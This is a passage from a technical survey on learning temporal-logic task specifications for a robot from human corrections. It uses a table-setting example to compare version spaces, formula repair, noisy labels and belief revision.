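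3. The learner picks another surviving formula, a rival, and looks for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree.
4. If there is no such trace, the two are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
5. If there is one, the person labels it. Either label refutes the hypothesis or the rival. If the hypothesis is wrong, the rival replaces it. The learner then deletes every other formula that contradicts the label.

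It stops when it cannot distinguish any survivor from the hypothesis. (The learner works through the formulas in order of size, adding the next size to the version space when it has finished with the last.)

Step 4 needs a search that can prove that no trace exists on which the two formulas disagree. Roy and Huang's procedure reads a possible trace one step at a time and tracks what the rest of the trace must satisfy for each formula. Take ¬Bowl U Plate and F Plate. After ∅, neither requirement has changed. After {Bowl}, the requirement for ¬Bowl U Plate has become "false", while F Plate still requires a plate. Adding the plate then satisfies F Plate but not ¬Bowl U Plate, which gives the trace r1. Each formula can produce only finitely many different requirements, so the search either finds a disagreement or checks every case and proves there is none.

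Their main theorem limits the number of questions. If the formulas in the class form N groups when equivalent ones are grouped together, the learner asks for at most N − 1 labels after the initial batch and ends with a formula equivalent to the target. Labels come from the target, so no label eliminates it. Every question separates two surviving groups, so every answer eliminates at least one. When the questions stop, all the surviving formulas are equivalent, and the target is among them.

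The theorem assumes that the class contains the target, that every label is correct, and that the search finds a disagreement whenever two formulas differ. It also assumes that the learner compares its hypothesis with all rivals, not just a shortlist, never runs out of comparisons, and does not let hints exclude formulas.

Identifying the formula among N candidates takes N − 1 labels if each label eliminates only one candidate. That is 7 labels for the 8 clause sets and 65,535 for the 65,536 possible rules about the table, although there are only 16 executions to label. Real runs need far fewer. With as many as 5.1 million candidates, Roy and Huang's learner needed fewer than seven labels on average beyond its initial ten.

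A second theorem covers a learner that may show only possible executions. The same argument applies, but two formulas that differ only on impossible executions count as the same. On this table, ¬Bowl U Plate and F (Plate ∧ ¬Bowl) are such a pair. The learner may return either, and the choice matters if the robot later becomes able to take objects off the table. The result also requires a complete search of the possible executions, because two formulas can agree on a few sampled executions and still disagree on others.

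Hints in words don't change any label. A hint used for ranking changes only the order of the rival formulas, so a wrong one may lead to unnecessary questions but rules out no formula. A hint used for pruning makes the learner search the matching formulas first and look further only if none of them fits the labels. Suppose the person says "the bowl has to be there" but would in fact accept a plate alone. Every formula in the pruned class rejects a plate alone, so no two of them disagree about it, and the learner never asks. If the initial batch didn't include that execution either, the learner finishes with a formula that is too strict. The same thing happened in one of Roy and Huang's runs. The target was G F a, the false hint was F a, and the learner returned F G a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace.

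### Testing the final formula

A person who cannot answer an equivalence query can still judge examples. Angluin proposed replacing each equivalence query with a run of random examples. If the hypothesis classifies them all correctly, the learner accepts it. Later hypotheses need longer runs to keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance within a set limit. For at least a 95% chance that the accepted hypothesis misclassifies at most 5% of examples, the first hypothesis must classify 74 examples correctly and the fifth must classify 130.

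Roy and Huang test only once, at the end. They fix the formula, draw P fresh traces independently from a stated distribution and ask the person to label them. With probability at least 1 − δ, either at least one label disagrees with the formula or the formula's error rate on that distribution is at most ln(1/δ)/P. If the error rate is ε, all P tests pass with probability (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. For δ = 0.05, 60 passing tests mean an error rate of at most 5%, and 300 mean at most 1%.

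This guarantee assumes that the labels are correct, that the draws are independent, and that the learner did not choose the formula by looking at the test traces. It does not assume that the class contains the target. Its weakness is that it depends on the distribution of test traces. If the robot's hypothesis is F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork and one test trace in a hundred starts with the bowl, all 60 tests pass about 55% of the time. The formula then has a low error rate but still lacks a clause that the person cares about.

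### When an assumption fails

Suppose the learner considers only the 8 clause sets, and the person wants no bowl before the plate but is content with an empty table, which no clause set expresses. The person accepts plate then bowl, rejects bowl then plate, accepts a plate alone and accepts plate, bowl, fork. Only ¬Bowl U Plate survives, and the learner stops. The person would also have accepted an empty table or a fork alone, both of which the formula rejects, but no other surviving candidate classified those two executions differently. Labelling the empty table as well would have eliminated every candidate and revealed the problem. Random tests catch the mistake more reliably, since 60 uniform random draws from the 16 executions would miss it about three times in ten thousand.

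Camacho and McIlraith's loop would find the right formula here, Plate R ¬Bowl, because it is not restricted to a fixed class of formulas and keeps raising the size limit. The drawback is that some formula always fits the data, as long as no trace is labeled both accepted and rejected. Neider and Gavran describe one that spells out the first step at which each accepted trace differs from each rejected one. Bad data therefore tends to produce a longer formula rather than a warning.

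A single wrong label can also go undetected. If the person accepts r1 by accident, the learner deletes all four clause sets that contain the until clause. If the person then correctly rejects a plate alone and the sequence plate, bowl, fork, only F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork remains, and it agrees with every label the learner has.

The vocabulary can also lack a proposition for what the person is correcting. Suppose the robot puts the plate face down and then adds the bowl, and the person rejects the result. No proposition describes which way up a plate is, so the trace is d1 again, now labeled as rejected, and no formula of any size can both accept and reject d1. If a fork was also on the table during the rejected run, the traces differ, and the learner finds a formula that fits them but includes G ¬Fork, even though the person has no objection to forks.

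### Teachers who choose their examples

A teacher who knows the formula and how the learner works can teach it with far fewer examples than the worst case requires. *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Learners with Preferences* (Xu, Chen and Topcu, 2020) studies such a teacher for formulas with deadlines, such as "a club appears within 2 steps". Its example has three symbols and deadlines from 0 to 4, which makes 15 formulas, and two traces are enough to teach one of them. The rejected trace has its first club one step too late, and the accepted trace has it at the last permitted step. The teacher can fill the remaining steps so that the two traces also rule out the formulas about the other two symbols.

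Their teacher uses the learner's order of preference, so it only has to eliminate the formulas that the learner would choose before the target. Suppose the target for the table is F Bowl alone. A learner with no preference needs two labels, a rejection of a plate by itself and an acceptance of r2, which breaks the other two clauses. A learner that prefers fewer clauses needs only the rejection, because F Bowl is then the smallest clause set left. It then has the right formula, although it hasn't excluded the stricter ones.

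Finding the best sequence of traces takes time doubly exponential in their length, so Xu and colleagues have the teacher pick, at each point, the trace that eliminates the most competing formulas. For a learner whose preferences are fixed, they prove that this takes at most log M + 1 times the minimum teaching effort, where M is the number of formulas the learner likes at least as much as the target. When the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis, the bound doubles and holds only under further conditions. In simulations with partly unpredictable learners, a teacher who could see the current hypothesis needed up to 27.5% fewer traces than one who could not.

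They also examine teaching with accepted traces only. This cannot work if the learner ranks some weaker formula at least as high as the target, because every trace that satisfies the target also satisfies the weaker formula. In the table example, no number of demonstrations will teach all three clauses to a learner that prefers fewer.

People who live with a robot don't choose examples in this way. They object to whatever it happens to do. Suppose the person intends all three clauses, the learner always holds one of the smallest surviving clause sets, and the robot carries out some execution that its hypothesis accepts. An unlucky week could go like this, with a rejection every day:

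| Day | Hypothesis | What the robot places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no clauses | fork |
| 2 | ¬Bowl U Plate | plate, fork |
| 3 | F Bowl | bowl, plate, fork |
| 4 | G ¬Fork | nothing |
| 5 | F Bowl ∧ ¬Bowl U Plate | plate, bowl, fork |
| 6 | G ¬Fork ∧ ¬Bowl U Plate | plate |
| 7 | F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork | bowl, plate |

Each rejection eliminates only that day's hypothesis, so the learner reaches the right formula after seven corrections, the most that Roy and Huang's theorem allows. A teacher who chose the examples would show only the last three executions in the table, each of which breaks a single clause. Those three labels identify the formula. Three is the minimum because the only unacceptable executions that a two-clause set accepts are those that break just the clause it lacks, so each of the three sets needs its own counterexample.

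A robot working in front of a person is in effect making an incomplete subset query, since it tries only some of the executions that its hypothesis accepts. Camacho and McIlraith's loop ends when the teacher confirms the formula, but a person who has stopped complaining has confirmed, at most, that the robot's recent executions were acceptable.

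## Formal analysis: changing the formula as little as possible

When the person rejects r1, the learner already has a partly correct formula, F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork. It can discard it and search for a new formula that fits all the labels, or it can edit the existing formula until it fits them.

### Starting again or editing

So far, d1 is labeled as accepted and r1 as rejected. A fresh search for the smallest formula that fits these labels can return X Plate, which places no constraint on bowls or forks. That formula accepts five of the 16 executions, and a robot that acts on it may put down a plate and a fork, then stop. Adding ¬Bowl U Plate to the old hypothesis keeps the bowl goal and the fork ban, and the resulting formula accepts only d1.

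The fresh search loses the fork ban because no label supported it. The ban came from how the first learner interpreted the demonstration. If Shah and colleagues' learner restarts with its original probabilities, 0.7 for the two-clause formula and 0.3 for the three-clause one, rejecting r1 eliminates the two-clause formula and raises the probability of the three-clause one to 1. A learner that restarts therefore loses only the information it did not store with the labels.

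An edit that answers only the latest correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose the hypothesis is F Bowl and the person rejects r2 (bowl, plate, fork). The learner adds G ¬Fork. Later the gripper slips and places the plate, then the bowl, then the fork, and the person accepts this run. The smallest edit deletes G ¬Fork, which leaves F Bowl, a formula that accepts r2. The right revision is F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), which fits both labels.

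It is safer to require the revised formula to be consistent with every label, as in a version space, and to use the old formula only to choose among the formulas that remain. The learner then needs a measure of how much each formula differs from the old one.

### Keeping the wording

The simplest measure compares the formulas as written. Zhang and colleagues treat a formula as a tree in which each operator is linked to its operands. F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork has five links: "and" to F, "and" to G, F to Bowl, G to "not", and "not" to Fork. Among the formulas that fit the labelled traces, their tool, ATLAS, looks for one that keeps as many old links as possible, and then minimises total size. In their example, the formula F green ∧ G ¬red requires a robot arm to reach a green region and avoid a red one. The designer later wants the arm to visit a blue region too, and ATLAS uses labelled traces to find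 a new formula, which is the old one with F blue added.

They also generated 20 repair problems of this kind in a simulator. ATLAS solved all 20 within the three-minute limit, while Flie, Neider and Gavran's program, solved one. Flie had no access to the old formula and had to list formulas that fit the traces until it reached an expected one. The result shows that the traces left many formulas open, but it is weak evidence about whether editing suits real corrections. The rejected traces also came from negating one part of the correct formula, which produces tidier mistakes than people usually see.

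Keeping the old clauses doesn't determine which new clause to add. Given only d1 and r1, this objective would add X Plate to F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork, because that takes three new links while the until clause takes five. The edited formula accepts the same single execution as the intended one, but it rejects an execution in which the robot waits a moment before starting.

ATLAS can also loosen a rule that is too strict. For example, the rule G (XrayMode → SpreaderIn) requires a radiation machine to have a spreader in place whenever it is in X-ray mode, but some accepted traces have the spreader out during a mode switch, while the beam is off. Zhang and colleagues let the tool add conditions on the left of the arrow or alternatives on the right, so the new rule can only be weaker. The ideal result here is G (XrayMode ∧ Fired → SpreaderIn). ATLAS solved 53 of 78 abstract problems of this type. The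 fork ban could be loosened in the same way, from G ¬Fork to G (Fork → Plate), which allows a fork only when the plate is down.

### Counting behaviours

A small change in wording can be a large change in meaning. Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, point out that one added negation can reverse a formula completely. Their tool, AuRUS, therefore uses two scores, each running from 0 to 1:

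- textual similarity = ½ (shared sub-formulas ÷ old sub-formulas + shared sub-formulas ÷ new sub-formulas)
- behavioural similarity = ½ (traces both accept ÷ traces the old formula accepts + traces both accept ÷ traces the new formula accepts)

AuRUS counts traces up to a fixed length. Counting the 16 executions of the dining table instead, the scores against F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork ("old") are:

| Revised formula | Textual | Behavioural | Executions accepted |
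|---|---|---|---|
| X Plate | 0 | 0.27 | 5 |
| old ∧ X Plate | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 |
| old ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| old ∧ (F Plate → (¬Bowl U Plate)) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 2 |
| ¬old | 0.93 | 0 | 13 |

The negated formula has the highest textual score and no behaviour in common with the original. (It rejects d1 as well, so the labels exclude it.)

The fourth formula preserves the most behaviour. Its new clause means "if a plate ever arrives, it arrives before the bowl", and it removes only the execution r1. The person who wants all three clauses will have to correct the robot again when it places a bowl alone. This happens with any purely behavioural measure, because the change that preserves the most behaviour is to delete only the rejected trace. To generalise from a rejection, the learner has to rule out some behaviour that nobody has rejected. A preference for short formulas encourages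 this, because exceptions take extra symbols to write.

Counting long traces one by one is impractical, so AuRUS converts each formula to an automaton and records in a matrix how many transitions lead from each state to each other state. The k-th power of the matrix gives the number of k-step paths, and AuRUS counts those that end in an accepting state. For infinite traces this count is only an estimate; in one example it is 108, while the exact answer is 351. But the ranking of formulas matters more than the exact counts, and AuRUS produced the same ranking as a precise counter in nine of ten batches of 50 formulas. It took two seconds a batch, against more than an hour for the precise counter.

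For finite traces, the same calculation is exact if the automaton is deterministic, since each trace then follows one path. It still counts impossible traces unless the learner adds a model of the world. For example, the until clause accepts 336 of the 512 three-step traces over Plate, Bowl and Fork, and in most of those an object disappears from the table.

### Repairs for tasks that cannot be carried out

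Most research on repairing temporal specifications, including Brizzio and colleagues' AuRUS, is designed for unrealisable specifications rather than human corrections. A specification is unrealisable if no controller can satisfy it under every behaviour of the environment. In AuRUS's running example, an arbiter shares a resource between two processes. It must eventually grant every request and must grant nothing while the resource is locked, but the environment may keep the resource locked forever. AuRUS mutates and recombines formulas, then scores each candidate on realisability and on the two similarities. For the arbiter it found an average of 467 working repairs per run, so an engineer still has to choose one.

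In *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014) consider a robot whose task is impossible in its surroundings and look for the closest task that is possible. The specification is an automaton with conditions on its transitions. A revision may only delete parts of those conditions, and its distance from the original is the number of parts deleted.

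Suppose the plates are stacked behind the bowls, so a bowl has to come out first. The automaton for ¬Bowl U Plate can stay in "waiting" as long as ¬Bowl holds, and it moves to "done" on Plate. Deleting ¬Bowl turns the rule into F Plate, while deleting Plate makes the automaton accept everything. Both revisions have distance 1, even though the first is modest and the second removes the whole rule. Finding the smallest revision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Kim and colleagues use a shortest-path heuristic that found the smallest revision in most of their tests.

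In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) repair only the numerical parameters of a formula, which they consider the most tedious and error-prone part to write. When the search for a controller fails, their software identifies the conflicting requirements and proposes a minimal set of repairs.

In one example, a car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² and must never be in an intersection at the same time as a second car. Both cars start from rest at the same distance from the intersection, and the second accelerates at 2 m/s². No permitted acceleration avoids the overlap. Lowering the minimum to about 0.67 m/s² lets the first car cross after the second, and raising the maximum to 6 m/s² lets it cross first. Lowering the minimum is the smaller change, but a passenger might prefer raising the maximum in order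 to cross sooner.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) comes closer to revising from corrections because it starts from an observed trace, one in which the environment breaks an assumption. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic that pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees about the system and allows controller synthesis in polynomial time. The revised assumptions must allow the observed trace, and the guarantees may be weakened only as far as needed to make the specification realisable.

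The arbiter example appears here too, this time with the assumption that the resource is never locked. When a lock occurs, an earlier method deletes both this assumption and the guarantee that the arbiter grants nothing during a lock, so the controller ignores locks. Weakening the assumption to "a locked resource is always eventually unlocked" instead keeps every guarantee.

If two repairs have the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with stronger assumptions, although weaker assumptions are usually preferred. A repair that allows much more than the observed trace may fit the next unexpected trace badly and force a guarantee to be given up later. If two repairs give up different guarantees, the method doesn't rank them. In their example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. If a trace has both conditions, one rule must be given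 up. Someone who knows that methane is explosive would keep the second rule, but the formulas give no reason to prefer it, so the method leaves the choice to a person.

### What carries over to corrections

The distances and much of the search apply directly. Kim and colleagues' search finds the minimal deletions that open some path through the automaton. If a single trace that should be accepted replaces the robot's surroundings, the same search finds the minimal deletions that make the automaton accept that trace. Rejections are harder, because the learner has to block every path the trace could take.

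When the formula is a set of clauses, there is only one smallest change that makes it accept a trace, which is to remove every clause the trace violates. To make it reject a trace, the learner can add any one clause that the trace violates, and distance from the old formula alone may not favour the right one.

For numerical thresholds, the quantitative version of signal temporal logic that Ghosh and colleagues use gives the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. Suppose the rule requires the bowl to come within 2 cm of its mat, and the person rejects a run in which it came no closer than 1.5 cm. The margin is 0.5 cm, so the threshold has to tighten by just over that much. Here too, the smallest change only just excludes the rejected run. If the deadline is 30 seconds and the person rejects a bowl that took 28, the smallest change sets the deadline just under 28, and the rule still accepts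 a bowl that takes 27. If the person had earlier accepted a bowl that took 15 seconds, any deadline from 15 to just under 28 fits the labels, and one near the middle is a more sensible guess.

The trigger for revision is different here. An unrealisable specification can be detected without a person, because the search for a controller fails. But F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork is realisable and r1 satisfies it, so the error can be detected only from the person's label.

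These methods also often change the formula in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues only loosen the specification, and Georgescu and colleagues only weaken assumptions and guarantees. F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork accepts r1, so every weaker formula does too. A robot that follows its hypothesis faithfully mostly receives corrections that require a stricter formula.

Loosening becomes useful after such a correction, because the robot may be unable to carry out a stricter formula. If the plates are behind the bowls, adding the until clause makes the task impossible. Kim and colleagues' method could then delete ¬Bowl, but this would let the robot repeat r1, which the person has just rejected. The labels therefore have to stay fixed during the repair. If no realisable formula fits them, the robot should tell the person that the plates are behind the bowls.

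### When the old formula is badly wrong

A small edit to a bad formula can preserve its mistakes. Suppose the person has no objection to forks. After the person rejects r1, the edited formula still contains G ¬Fork, so the robot never puts down a fork and the person never has a reason to mention it. A robot that had started again with X Plate might soon put one down, and one acceptance would show that forks are allowed. If the person does object to forks, starting again leads to one misplaced fork and one complaint. People tend to see the mistakes that result from forgetting a clause, but they may never notice the restriction that results from keeping a wrong one.

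The edited formula must still fit every label, so any old mistake that survives is one that no label contradicts. A learner that starts again and drops the ban on forks has no more evidence for its choice than an editor that keeps the ban. The better choice depends on where the clause came from. A designer who wrote G ¬red for a robot arm presumably had a reason. A learner that inferred G ¬Fork from one demonstration without forks had very little evidence, and a sensible distance would count deleting that clause as a small change. Theories of rational belief revision similarly rank beliefs by how reluctant a person should be to give them up.

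The learner can also test a clause it has kept. For example, it can show the person the sequence plate, bowl, fork and use that one label to decide whether to keep the ban. Such tests are worth doing for clauses based on little evidence, and they can be run in simulation if a misplaced object would do harm.

The objection is stronger against methods that can make only certain kinds of edit. No combination of the three original clauses fits the person who wants no bowl before the plate but is content with an empty table. Zhang and colleagues' objective avoids this problem, up to the size limit the user sets, because the new formula must match the labels, while closeness to the old one is only a preference. If every formula near the old one contradicts a label, the tool has to choose one further away, and it can abandon the old formula entirely.

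## Formal analysis: corrections that contradict earlier evidence

Every method so far holds the labels fixed and changes the formula until it matches them. That fails if the labels contradict each other. If the person rejects r1, the run with the bowl first, on Monday and accepts the same run on Thursday, no formula of any size can match both verdicts, because a formula is either true or false of a trace.

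### Conflicts that depend on the class

Labels on different traces can also conflict, but only when the hypothesis class is limited. Suppose the person rejects r1 and accepts r2, which is r1 with a fork added at the end. Of the 8 clause sets, only those with the until clause reject r1. But r2 breaks that clause too, so accepting r2 rules those sets out, leaving none. With clause sets, labels conflict whenever a rejected trace breaks only clauses that accepted traces also break.

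A learner that can write any formula doesn't have this problem because, as mentioned earlier, some formula always fits unless a trace carries both labels. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, sketch the argument, and so do Neider and Roy. With the gaps filled in, it goes as follows:

1. Take an accepted trace u and a rejected trace v. If they differ at some step, find the first such step i and a proposition p that is true there in one trace and false in the other. Putting i copies of X in front of p, or of ¬p, gives a formula that is true on u and false on v.
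2. If one trace is the beginning of the other, no step differs, but the lengths do. The formula with n copies of X in front of "true" holds exactly on traces with more than n steps, and it or its negation separates u from v.
3. For each accepted trace, join with "and" the formulas that separate it from every rejected trace. Then join these groups with "or".

Each accepted trace satisfies its own group, and each rejected trace fails at least one formula in every group. (Neither sketch spells out step 2. Neider and Roy's survey also swaps "and" and "or" in step 3, and the swapped formula can misjudge traces of both kinds.)

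For the labels above and the demonstration d1, the recipe gives X Plate ∨ X X X true, which means that the plate goes down at once or the run has at least four steps. This formula fits all three labels but would let the robot do anything with three objects. Gaglione and colleagues note that such formulas grow with the square of the number of traces and do not give concise descriptions.

Whether two runs count as the same trace also depends on small details of the recording. If the robot paused for one step on Thursday, the accepted trace is ∅, ∅, {Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl}, which differs from r1. The formula X ¬Bowl, "no bowl at the next step", then fits the demonstration, Monday's rejection and Thursday's acceptance. An exact learner would adopt this timing rule and report no conflict, even though the two corrections contradict each other about order.

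Some learners avoid the contradiction by never asking about the same trace twice. All the formulas in Roy and Huang's version space agree on every trace the person has labelled, so showing r1 again would not help their learner choose between them. The learner reports failure if it never finds a formula that fits the labels, and Roy and Huang leave noisy labels to future work. CAPAL, the automaton learner inside *CEDAR*, stores the first answer about each trace and reuses it.

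### Five causes, one record

The record "r1 rejected, r1 accepted" can arise in several ways:

- A slip. The person pressed the wrong button on one of the two days, so one label is wrong.
- A change of mind. Monday's label was right on Monday, but the person no longer cares about the order.
- Two teachers. One member of the household wants the plate first and another doesn't. Both labels are right, but for different rules.
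- A missing proposition. The person wants the plate first when guests are present and doesn't care otherwise. There is one rule and both labels are right, but the trace leaves out the fact that the rule depends on.
- A recording error. The camera missed something, so the person judged a different run from the one on file.

Researchers who learn automata by testing a running system have a similar problem. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) attributes different outputs for the same input to noise or to a system that changes during learning, and observes that standard learners cannot easily recover from either. Its framework makes the tree of observations a central object so that any existing learner can handle conflicts in the record.

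*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) handles recording errors by allowing up to k wrong entries per trace, where an entry is the truth value of one proposition at one step. For k = 1, r1 stands for a group of ten traces: r1 itself and the nine variants that each change one of its entries (three steps times three propositions). A formula fits the label if it fits at least one trace in the group.

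Suppose the learner holds the until clause and the person accepts r1. If the camera missed the plate for one step, the actual run could have been ∅, {Plate, Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl}. The until clause is true on this variant, so the conflict disappears. But allowing for camera errors also weakens Monday's rejection. F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork accepts r1 but rejects the variant with an unseen fork at the last step, so the learner can keep this wrong formula by attributing the conflict to a camera error. A model of what the robot can physically do would exclude both variants, because the robot moves one object at a time and each variant has two objects arriving in the same step.

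### Tolerating a share of errors

Gaglione and colleagues let the formula get some labels wrong. They define the loss as the fraction of traces that the formula misclassifies:

l(S, φ) = (number of traces in S that φ misclassifies) ÷ |S|

The user sets a threshold κ, and the learner looks for the smallest formula whose loss is at most κ. It uses a MaxSAT solver, a relative of the SAT solvers described earlier, which must satisfy every hard constraint and maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The hard constraints encode the formula and its truth on each trace, as in the SAT search. Each trace also has one soft constraint, which is satisfied when the formula's verdict matches the label. The learner finds the best formula of size 1, then of size 2, and so on, stopping when the loss is at most κ.

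This works well for an isolated mistake. Suppose the record holds ten accepted runs with the plate first, five rejected runs with the bowl first, and one bowl-first run that the person accepted by accident, all with different pauses. A learner that must fit every label has to add an exception for the pause length in the accidentally accepted run. With κ = 0.1, the until clause qualifies because it gets only one run in 16 wrong, an error rate of about 0.06. The search returns it or an equally short formula such as G (Bowl → Plate), "whenever the bowl is down, so is the plate".

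The learner cannot distinguish a first correction from an isolated slip, though. Suppose the record contains only the ten accepted runs and one rejection, of r1. The formula F Bowl has size 2 and misclassifies only the rejected run, for an error rate of 1/11, or about 0.09. This is below the threshold, so the search stops there and the learner ignores its only correction. It never reaches the until clause, which has size 4 and fits all eleven labels.

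The person may then reject r1 again. If the learner counts this as a new label, ignoring both rejections gives a loss of 2/12, or about 0.17, and the search continues. But Gaglione and colleagues define the sample as a set, in which a repeated trace with the same label appears once. Taken literally, this definition means that further rejections of r1 have no effect.

With a fixed share, the learner may also ignore more labels as the record grows. At κ = 0.1 it may ignore one label in ten, or ten in a hundred. Every acceptable dinner adds an accepted run, which raises the number of old corrections the learner may ignore. This is reasonable if slips are equally likely on every label. But a robot that works well most days collects corrections slowly, so the number it may ignore can grow faster than the number it receives.

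Gaglione and colleagues also define a version of the loss in which each trace has a positive weight and the weights add up to 1. They use it to build decision trees out of small formulas, but the weights could also express how much to trust each label. If the rejection of r1 gets half the total weight and each of the ten demonstrations gets 0.05, ignoring the rejection adds 0.5 to the loss. The learner has to fit any label whose weight exceeds κ, even if that label was the slip. Weights that shrink as labels age would suit a person who changes their mind.

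The definition doesn't allow a trace to have both labels. A program could handle such a trace by giving each label its own soft constraint, but any formula it picks will violate one of them. If the constraints have equal weights, violating either adds the same loss, so the program's preference for small formulas determines the result, which usually leaves out the order clause.

### Weighing labels by probability

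Shah and colleagues base their update rules for accepted and rejected traces on one simplifying assumption. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible patterns of true and false clauses, and the learner treats them all as equally likely. The formula accepts a trace only if every clause is true, which is one pattern. If the teacher picks at random among acceptable traces, each accepted trace therefore has a probability proportional to 2ᴺ. The formula rejects the other 2ᴺ − 1 patterns, so each rejected trace has a probability proportional to 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). If the label contradicts the formula, the learner uses a small number ε instead.

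| Clauses | Accepted trace that satisfies the formula | Rejected trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8/7 |

If an accepted trace satisfies both a three-clause and a one-clause formula, it favours the three-clause formula by 4 to 1. If a rejected trace violates both, it favours the one-clause formula by 7 to 4. The three-clause formula rejects seven in eight patterns, while the one-clause formula rejects only half, so a correctly predicted rejection is weaker evidence for the three-clause formula.

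The 2020 paper misprints the ratio for rejected traces. The left-hand side shows the accepted label, and the denominator uses the first formula's clause count instead of the second's, which would turn 7 to 4 into 7 to 1. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, an earlier journal paper by Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), gives the correct ratio.

Suppose r1 is rejected on Monday and accepted on Thursday. The two-clause formula F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork accepts r1, so it scores 4 for the acceptance and ε for the rejection. The formula with all three clauses scores ε for the acceptance and 8/7 for the rejection. The ε cancels, leaving a ratio of 4 to 8/7, or 7 to 2, in favour of the two-clause formula. If that formula's probability started at 0.7, as in Shah and colleagues' example, it rises to about 0.89, so one acceptance and one rejection have moved the learner towards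 the more permissive formula.

If this happens repeatedly, the learner becomes more confident in the two-clause formula. Five acceptances and five rejections of r1 multiply the odds in its favour by 3.5⁵, or about 525. But someone who accepts a run five times and rejects it five times is probably not making slips. Two people may be answering, or the verdict may depend on something the trace leaves out, and the learner's growing confidence would hide this. If one label has a majority, it wins, because each surplus vote shifts the odds by a factor of roughly 1/ε.

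The order of the labels never matters, because the learner multiplies the factors together. It reaches the same result whether a person rejects r1 three times in spring and accepts it three times in autumn, or alternates between three rejections and three acceptances.

The value of ε decides how much evidence one label can overturn. The 2020 paper gives no value. Shah and colleagues' 2019 paper prints

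ε = 4 × log 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + ½|Ω|(|Ω| − 1))

where T is the set of conditions that might have to hold always and Ω the set of things that might have to happen. The bracket counts the clauses in the longest possible formula. They chose ε so that one violating demonstration would cancel four satisfying ones. On a table with one possible ban, on the fork, and two required objects, the plate and the bowl, the bracket is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the printed value is about 11. This cannot be a small probability. The number makes sense as −log ε, which gives ε = 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015.

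With that value, a single correction has a strong but limited effect. Suppose the person who has no view on order but always reaches for the plate first now accepts r1. This label easily restores the two-clause formula after ten demonstrations but fails to restore it after twenty.

One experiment in the journal paper raises doubts about which value the software used. The learner was given 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with eight pieces around a centrepiece. Under one choice of prior probabilities, the formula it ranked first required the fork before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations had broken that order. The bracket here is 37, so under the −log reading a single violation should halve the support for that clause 148 times, while the other demonstrations could double it only 67 times. If the program instead used the printed number, about 103, as the factor for a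 violation, the four violations would halve the support only about 21 times in total and the clause would survive. An incomplete search could also explain the result, since the program samples formulas rather than checking them all. In either case, a learner that tolerates errors treated four sound demonstrations as noise.

Shah and colleagues' 2019 paper also tests a simpler factor that ignores the number of clauses and equals 1 − ε if the label agrees with the formula and ε if it doesn't. Contradictory labels on r1 then cancel exactly, and the learner returns to 0.7 and 0.3. In their simulations, though, the version that counts clauses recovered complete specifications from demonstrations better, because the simpler one favoured short, uninformative formulas.

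Both versions assume a single, unchanging rule and labels that are independent of each other. The 2020 paper also assumes that the teacher's assessments are perfect, so its ε is a safeguard and not a model of human error.

### Giving the newest label priority

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied contradictory information since the 1980s as belief revision. The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains its own logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revising K by a new sentence p, of which four matter most here:

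- Success: the revised set contains p.
- Consistency: the revised set is consistent if p is.
- Vacuity: if K doesn't contain ¬p, revision just adds p and whatever follows.
- Inclusion: the revised set contains nothing beyond what K and p together imply.

The standard construction has two steps. The agent first gives up ¬p, removing as little else as possible, and then adds p.

In the table example, the learner's beliefs are the statements about the person's rule that hold in every surviving formula. Vacuity is then ordinary filtering of the version space. Suppose earlier corrections have left only the formula with all three clauses, and the person now accepts r1. Success requires the learner to believe that r1 is acceptable, so it gives up the until clause. The nearest clause set that accepts r1 is F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork, which keeps the bowl goal and the fork ban.

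If the acceptance was a mistake, the learner immediately loses a correct clause, however many times the person had rejected r1. If two teachers disagree, the learner adds or removes the order clause depending on who spoke last. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, explain that the theory assumes the world stays the same, new information is more reliable than old beliefs, and the agent keeps as many of its old beliefs as it can. They add that giving new information precedence is clearly wrong in some situations.

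Freund and Lehmann also point out that the AGM postulates hardly restrict a series of revisions, which is what a robot at a dinner table goes through. They propose an extra postulate under which, if an input contradicts the old beliefs, the revised beliefs depend only on the input. If two learners both believe the until clause but only one also believes the fork ban, the two learners would have to agree about forks after the person accepts r1. Freund and Lehmann admit that readers may dislike this at first, and they suspect that AGM is the wrong framework for repeated revision.

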